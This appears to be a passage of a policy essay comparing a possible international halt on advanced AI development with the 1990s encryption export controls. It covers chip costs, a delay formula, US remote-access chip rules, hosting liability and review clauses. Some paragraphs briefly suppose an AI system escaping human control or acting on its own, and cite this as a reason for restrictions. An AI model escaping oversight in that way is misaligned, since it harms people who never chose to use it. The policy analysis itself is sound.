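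### Cost, chips and the number of producers

Eric Young wrote SSLeay alone in his spare time. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 3,800 chips would cost nearly $120 million, not including the building, electricity or staff.

Distillation makes catching up cheaper. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A regime would partly prevent this, because its members would stop building the stronger models that outsiders copy.

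The most important difference is that AI depends on chips. In the 1990s no government could have stopped a Finnish student from programming by withholding hardware, because any computer would do. France has no company that makes leading AI chips, so it depends on American designs and Asian factories. China is less dependent, and Jamison cites reports that a strong Chinese model of June 2026 was trained on Chinese-made chips. Chip controls may therefore work better on allies than on the rivals they were mainly meant for.

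Control of chips also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a job that takes 3,800 chips today would fit on 16 in about five years, and the draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, without monitoring. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better methods. Research is harder to police than chips, and restricting it is much harder to reconcile with free speech.

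There are also far fewer producers. The 1999 encryption survey listed hundreds of foreign companies, while in October 2026 only one allied company had an open model close to the leading Chinese ones. A few governments could plausibly keep track of so few companies. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. The government of a country outside the regime may also have its own reasons to stop publication. Jamison wrote that in July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models.

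These advantages apply only before the weights are published. Afterward, any competent company can adapt them, and a regime would have to watch a very large number of people.

### Old weights, and who gains from them

A 1996 copy of PGP with a 128-bit key would still resist a brute-force key search today. AI models go out of date much faster. Mistral's lead in coding among downloadable models, for example, lasted a week. As long as the leading companies keep improving their models, a published model lets foreigners catch up only temporarily, and a control that keeps them six months behind can continue to maintain that gap.

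But if a regime stops its members from building better models, the ones already published won't go out of date. The French weights would remain among the best available, and people could improve them with further training, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. The argument that AI models go out of date faster than encryption software is therefore a good reply to the encryption precedent when the policy is ordinary export controls, but a poor one when the policy is a halt on development.

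Encryption and AI also differ in who benefits when everyone has them. Widely used encryption protected its users and hurt mostly those trying to read their messages, including the police. The same AI model can help one person fix a software flaw and another exploit it. Stout argues that cheap open models may be the only affordable way to check for phishing and review security logs on billions of devices. EFF, which fought the encryption controls in court, makes a similar point about the June directive, citing security experts who said the sanctions kept defenders from using the best models to find flaws before attackers did.

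That argument works well for software, where finding a flaw usually leads to a fix. It is weaker for biological weapons, which Scher and colleagues give as a possible case where attack is cheap and defense is infeasible. It also doesn't address an AI system that escapes human control, which could harm people who never chose to use it. If those dangers are real, governments have a better reason to restrict AI than they had to restrict encryption, though that doesn't make the restriction easier to enforce.

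### When one release is enough

The purpose of a control determines how much foreign supply matters. The encryption controls were meant to slow the use of strong encryption. Officials could therefore admit that good foreign programs existed and still defend the controls, because few people used those programs.

A ban meant to keep a dangerous system from existing can fail even if most people never download the system. A single copy is enough if it can help a criminal group make a weapon. If the danger is that the system acts on its own, one running copy may be enough, even if its developer never published it.

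*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that publication makes the problem permanent. A regime would then have to control running models as well as training them, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. Their limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored chips would do little to stop people from running a published model, because a compressed copy of Mistral Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B300s, which have roughly the computing power of ten H100s. The same limit would be a serious obstacle to training a successor, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 calculations.

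Foreign availability is therefore a stronger objection to an AI ban of this kind than it was to the encryption controls. The members would have to prevent the first release, or at least delay it long enough for the delay to be useful.

### How much time could a regime buy?

Without the regime, a forbidden level of ability would first appear in a member state. With the regime, it would first appear in the ally. The time bought is therefore the ally's normal lag behind the members plus any delay that the regime imposes:

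time bought = L + D

L is the lag in months and D is the added delay. To put a number on D, suppose the regime leaves the ally with one kth of the chips it would otherwise have used. The ally then has to wait until better methods have cut the computing it needs by a factor of k. If the requirement falls to a third each year, the wait in months is

D = 12 × log k / log 3

With half the chips, D is about 8 months, and with a tenth it is about 25. The calculation assumes that:

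- the members obey their own rules;
- no other country outside the regime is ahead of the ally;
- the ally gets no more chips while it waits;
- it publishes the weights as soon as the model reaches the forbidden level.

| Ally's lag | Ally keeps all its chips | Ally has half the chips | Ally has a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 14 months | 31 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 20 months | 37 months |
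| 24 months | 24 months | 32 months | 49 months |

In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. By July 2026, Stout took Kimi K3 as a sign that open models might trail closed ones by quarters rather than years.

The figures in the delay column depend on the pace of research. Much of that research happens in countries that would belong to the regime, so progress might slow once they stopped doing it. If the computing requirement fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, cutting the ally to a tenth of its chips would delay it by 68 months instead of 25. A single discovery could also shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the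 computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would cut the delay from 25 months to less than four.

Whether the time is enough depends on the regime's aim. If software companies need half a year to fix flaws that a new model could find, even the top left figure in the table would be enough, provided no published model can already find them. If one can, the regime gives those companies no head start on attackers. Scher and colleagues want time to learn how to control AI that is smarter than people. They say five years might not be enough and that a halt could last decades, but every figure in the table is under five years.

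A more modest aim is to keep general AI out of most offices and schools in the member states. A foreign release would not end that effort, because most companies would obey the law. This aim is the closest to what the encryption controls partly achieved.

The assumption about other countries matters most. In late 2026, Chinese developers had published stronger models than Mistral's. If the regime did not include China, the relevant lag would be that of Chinese developers, and persuading France to join would not delay the first release.

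### Recruiting the ally

The members could offer the ally incentives to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then imposing economic sanctions if that fails. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country, but they acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to form one.

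The US government once designed an offer of this kind. The AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced, set chip quotas for many countries. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm, the quota equaled about 50,000 high-end chips, and a country could double it by giving the United States certain assurances. But a doubled quota would not have tempted France, which another law firm, Hogan Lovells, lists with Canada, Japan and South Korea among the destinations the rule favored. The regime would have to offer such countries something else, or threaten to take away chips they already expected to get.

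The commercial gain from staying out also grows as more countries join. If every democracy except France banned general AI, French companies would be the only ones in friendly countries that could legally build it, and customers outside the regime would have few other suppliers. A government could also sign the agreement but exempt published weights, much as the Wassenaar members exempted free encryption software. In one respect this would be worse than openly refusing to sign, because the other members would have less reason to keep pressing that government.

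### Conditions on chips and cloud access

The United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, showing how a regime could put pressure on countries outside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targeted Chinese companies that rented American chips in other countries. The bureau's earlier opinions on remote use had allowed such rentals, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

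According to Stout, the White House believed that Moonshot had reached the restricted chips it used for Kimi K3 through Thailand.

The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip speed. That is about 760 high-end chips, by the conversion in Perkins Coie's account of the earlier quotas.

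If a Norwegian data center buys 2,000 such chips for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, it now needs an American license, even though the chips are already in Norway. Centers that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

The rule goes further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Advanced chips going there need a license unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. The bureau also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under American export rules.

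The first responses were cooperative. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. Two days after the announcement, CNA reported in *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) that Malaysia would require compliance. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, so it had a lot to lose. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-center boom. These statements are too early to show whether data centers will comply, but no government could have put comparable pressure on Finland over SSH.

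The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's control on model weights. American policy had thus moved from controlling the weights to controlling the hardware used to produce them.

A regime would need much stricter conditions to stop an ally from doing forbidden training. The November rule does not restrict what a French company trains in its own data center, and its threshold is far too high for the draft agreement's purposes. 760 chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations a second, would pass 10^24 calculations in about 15 days. The members would have to sell chips to France only on condition that nobody there used them for forbidden training, and send inspectors to check.

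If the United States withheld chips, those France already has would keep working, and Mistral's are already in Europe. If the threat to withhold chips succeeded, it would also give every ally a reason to find another supplier. Stout says Chinese chips may still be a generation behind, but that the gap is narrowing and China has plentiful electricity to run more of them. A regime that depended on withholding chips would also need the American government to give up sales for years, which the government may not be willing to do. In January 2026, the government set terms for selling some advanced chips directly to China, limiting shipments of each product to half the amount sold to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

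### Limits on hosting and use at home

The members could instead accept that the French weights exist and restrict what their own companies do with them. Most people would use a large model through a hosting company, which a government can identify and fine. In 2026 Washington was already discussing whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare.

A US ban on the model file itself would be harder to defend in court. Stout notes that putting a foreign developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to that company but does not stop an American from downloading its free model. He adds that courts have used the emergency-powers law's exemption for informational materials to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. He thinks rules on services and transactions, such as the order against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, are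 more likely to survive a challenge.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Judge Patel's encryption rulings suggest these protections might be a short deadline for officials to decide and prompt review by a court.

Hosting rules could keep the French model out of most products in the member states. They would not stop people elsewhere from using it, or a criminal who rents a server in a country outside the regime. They could also leave defenders in the member states with weaker tools than their attackers have. These drawbacks may be acceptable if the regime only wants to limit ordinary use, but hosting rules are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe because they mainly restrict the people least likely to cause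 one.

### A review clause

The regime could also require its members to reconsider a restriction once someone outside it publishes a comparable model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* gives the basic reason, which is that the added risk from releasing a model depends on what people can already get, so it may be low if comparable open models exist. The added risk varies between users, because a government may have strong closed models that a small group lacks.

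The four-part test and deadlines in the old Export Administration Act are a reasonable starting point, but an AI version would need different evidence. A French model might match a restricted one at programming but be much worse at planning an attack. Reviewers should therefore test the specific abilities that led to the restriction, with safeguards removed from both models. They should also examine what further training can add.

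Such a clause could let one publisher set the limit for everybody. If each foreign release automatically allowed members to build equally capable models, those models would help outsiders produce the next release, and the limit would keep rising. A company that wanted to end the regime could do so by publishing a model. The encryption controls never faced this problem because foreigners already had strong ciphers and gained no new capability from another one.

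The clause should therefore require a decision by a fixed date and leave the result open. If the aim is commercial, or attackers already have the restricted ability, the members should usually lift the restriction, because it then reduces their own companies' sales and gives little protection. If the aim is to prevent systems that nobody can control, a foreign release is no evidence that the next one will be safe, and the members might reasonably keep their own limit and try to stop the ally from training a successor.
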